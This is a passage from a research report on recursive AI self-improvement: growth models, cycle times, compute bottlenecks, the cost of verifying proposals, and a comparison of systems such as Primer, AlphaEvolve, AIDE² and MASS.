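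This result would reverse if algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year while effort still tripled, because the threshold would fall to about 7% and 9% would be enough. But effort may be growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's team called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a substantial acceleration.

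Recent data do not settle the matter. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed how well 13 OpenAI models predicted text from the company's own code. The models' loss, or error, fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Loss also falls when a company trains larger models, so the change doesn't show how much came from better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such a change can speed up progress once without any feedback.

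In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of yearly model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better designs. Searches such as Primer changed only the model design. A numerical optimizer could select documents by their effect on a model's score, but it couldn't read them or write better ones. If the result holds for large models, much of the room for improving language models is in the data, where a system that uses language has an advantage. The result may not hold for AI that learns from games or physical experiments.

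### How long each cycle takes

How fast a process grows depends on how long each cycle takes as well as on the return from each cycle. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled every two minutes because some of the neutrons came from slow radioactive decay. With the same return from fast neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

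The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point about AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The growth equation assumes that each improvement immediately helps with the next, but a company has to finish training a model before it can use it. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number of cycles fit into any period. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so growth cannot reach infinity by any date, however large the gains.

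Suppose each cycle adds the square of the current level. Starting from 10, the level rises to 110, then 12,210, then about 149 million. It grows far faster than exponentially but is finite after every cycle. Even with a constant gain per cycle, the level can grow without bound in a finite time if the cycles shorten quickly enough. If they take a year, then six months, then three months and so on, infinitely many would fit into two years.

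Ord thinks a minimum cycle time is likely. Suppose that in the case with a ratio of 2, each cycle doubled the software and took at least three months. Progress would speed up until the fifth doubling and then settle at 16-fold a year. It would meet this report's definition of an explosion only while speeding up, but Ord warns that a steady tenfold speedup could already be dangerous.

Some cycles are much shorter than others. An agent can rewrite its harness in seconds, but better pre-training takes months and a new way of making chips can take decades. Ord expects the short cycles to run out of gains soon because they change only a small part of the system. AIDE² fits this expectation, since its harness's score levelled off at about the same point under two different improvers. Optimizers without language can also have short cycles. The ones that trained one another in 2021 changed trainers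 every few hours, while a company needs months to train a new language model.

Besides the delay between cycles, part of each gain can be lost in development before it reaches the next system. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model of this loss. The feedback can be strong even if people still do much of the work, provided they evaluate and use the AI's contributions efficiently.

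Ord also shows that no measurement of the ratio can prove an explosion is under way, because whether growth goes to infinity depends on how it behaves at levels nobody has reached. Returns that look high now may fall later.

### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and making the researchers more numerous does not supply more chips. Whitfill and Wu examine this problem by splitting research effort into labour and computing for experiments. They hold the computing fixed while AI multiplies the labour. The result depends on how easily labour can replace computing:

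- If labour replaces computing easily, an explosion still requires only that a/b exceed 1.
- In an intermediate case, labour's share of research reduces the ratio. If labour counts for half, a ratio of 2 has the effect of a ratio of 1, and growth is only exponential.
- If research needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, extra labour soon adds almost nothing. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

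The main reply is that more thought can make up for fewer experiments. Researchers can choose their tests more carefully, or run small ones and predict the results at full size. One agent in AI4AI-Bench did something similar when it built a tool that tested combinations of models 500 times as fast.

Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily computing and research labour can replace each other, using spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per researcher. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where any value above 1 means that the two replace each other easily. But leading models also grew, so experiments on nearly full-size models became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw computing, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically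 indistinguishable from zero and means that neither can replace the other.

Neither estimate is strong evidence, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. The assumption matters most for the second estimate, because it fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance.

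Small experiments can also mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each input, might save about 10% in a small training run but make a large one four times as efficient. Past growth in computing would then have made such discoveries look better than they would in an explosion, when computing stays nearly constant, so estimates of a/b would be too high.

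Davidson thinks the error is small, because companies probably compare models trained only a few months apart. In another invented example, holding computing power constant for a year lowers the measured gain from about threefold to 2.5-fold. He wants companies to publish the figures needed to check this.

A shortage of computing power for experiments should hurt searches without language more than searches that use a language model, because a language model can use stored knowledge in place of some trials. Zoph and Le's search, for example, required training 12,800 networks.

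### The cost of checking

Every route has to test its proposals, and most proposals fail. The cost of one improvement is

(cost of a proposal + cost of a check) / share of proposals that succeed

Suppose that random changes are free and one in 1,000 works, while a language model's proposals cost $1 each and one in 14 works, roughly the rate at which AIDE² accepted rewrites. If each check costs $10, an improvement costs $10,000 by random change and $154 with the language model. If each check costs a tenth of a cent, an improvement costs $1 by random change and $14 with the language model. Language is therefore most valuable where checks are expensive, as the weak reading of Jilk's claim also predicts.

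Checking can still take most of a language-model system's compute. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured this for agents that improve their notes, skills or harness as they work through a series of programming tasks. The underlying language model's weights stayed fixed. The "tax" is the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) that the agent uses to improve itself.

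In three of the methods, Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI, checking made up 75% to 94% of the tax. On one series of 89 tasks, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest skills it already had and 182 million to do the tasks.

Zhang and colleagues compared these three methods with a much simpler one. After every four tasks, the agent reviewed its failures and revised a single short note, without testing whether the revision helped. Across two language models and two series of tasks, this method did at least as well as the other three and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. The table shows one of the four comparisons.

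| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens, including self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement | 69.7% | 186 million |
| Short note | 78.7% | 215 million |
| Meta-Harness | 77.5% | 763 million |

The short note and Meta-Harness differed by only one task out of 89, so they performed equally well. Meta-Harness used more tokens to make its improvements, but an agent can reuse an improvement many times. On the tasks themselves, Meta-Harness used about 30 million fewer tokens than the note method. If it stopped updating and kept saving tokens at that rate, it would make up for the extra tokens after roughly 1,700 tasks, which might be worthwhile for a company that runs millions of tasks.

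Skipping the checks is riskier when an agent changes its own code or weights, since a bad change can damage everything that follows. But *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no general checking procedure can accept every change that improves a program and reject every change that doesn't. Such a procedure is possible if the tests are limited and the list of proposed changes is finite, because it can try them all. The proof applies whether or not the program uses language.

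Tan and colleagues argue that self-improvement is possible only in fields where results can be checked, and that ability determines only whether it is worthwhile. This fits the evidence so far, since nearly all the clear gains are in speed, error or test scores. If they are right, a reliable evaluator that is easy to run may matter more to self-improvement than language.

### The three routes side by side

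The table compares systems from all three routes. Its last column draws on the distinction between structural and effective recursion, which *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) takes from Duan and colleagues. Recursion is structural if an earlier revision controls a later round of improvement. It is effective if that revision also produces better successors on a comparable budget.

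| System | What it improved | Gain | Cost of the search | Transfer | Did the gain help produce the next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No language** | | | | | |
| Primer | Transformer architecture | Half the computing for equal quality | About 1,150 TPU-days | Worked in larger models; engineers still use one of its changes | No |
| Optimizers that trained one another (2021) | The optimizers themselves | From random weights to better than tuned Adam | 500,000 processor cores for 10 days | Tested only on familiar kinds of task | Yes, structurally; no equal-budget test |
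| VeLO | Training of small models | Over four times as fast as tuned Adam on about half of 83 tasks | About 4,000 TPU-months | Weaker on large models and long runs | No better successor |
| **Language model in evolutionary search** | | | | | |
| AlphaEvolve | A kernel used to train Gemini | 1% less training time | Google gives no figure | The same method improved chips and data centres | The gain reached Gemini; nobody tested the effect on later searches |
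| **Language-model agents** | | | | | |
| Karpathy's autoresearch | Training code for a small model | 11% less time to match GPT-2 | 700 runs of about five minutes | The changes worked in a larger model | No |
| AIDE² | Harness of a research agent | Grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778 | Eight days | Better on four outside benchmarks | Structurally, in one test; no clear advantage |
| MASS | Weights and workflows | New model preferred in 69.9% of judgements | Two training cycles | Mixed | Yes, effectively, for one cycle |

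Only three of these gains can be expressed as savings in training compute. If ordinary progress makes training six times more compute-efficient each year, Primer's halving of training compute equals about four and a half months of progress. Autoresearch's 11% gain equals a little over three weeks, and AlphaEvolve's 1% gain equals two days. By that measure, Primer's search, which didn't use language, is far ahead, but the comparison is unfair in several ways.

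The compute budgets are hard to compare. Karpathy's 700 training runs took at most about 60 GPU-hours, a tiny fraction of Primer's search, but his agent depended on a pretrained language model. Training a model on 20,000 chips for a month would take 600,000 chip-days, more than 500 times Primer's search. Some of the model's training compute should count toward the experiment, but not all of it, because the same model has many other uses.

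Returns also depend on when a search takes place. Primer's search took place when the Transformer was about four years old and engineers had made fewer improvements to it. AlphaEvolve worked on code that Google's engineers had already optimized for the company's largest models. If ideas get harder to find, a later search takes more effort to produce the same gain, even with a better search method.

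The search spaces differ just as much. Primer could rearrange an entire architecture, while AlphaEvolve changed one kernel. Even reducing that kernel's runtime to zero would have saved only about 5% of Gemini's training time.

Researchers could compare the routes better by estimating the growth model's a and b for each one. To estimate a, they could give each route the same starting code and evaluator, then run it with one, ten and a hundred units of computing. They could repeat this from code that was already better to estimate b. The closest experiment so far is Tan and colleagues' MetaRSI, which uses only language models. Liu and colleagues report that over five rounds its updated improver gained 26.2 points and the original 20.7. With both, each round added less than the one before.
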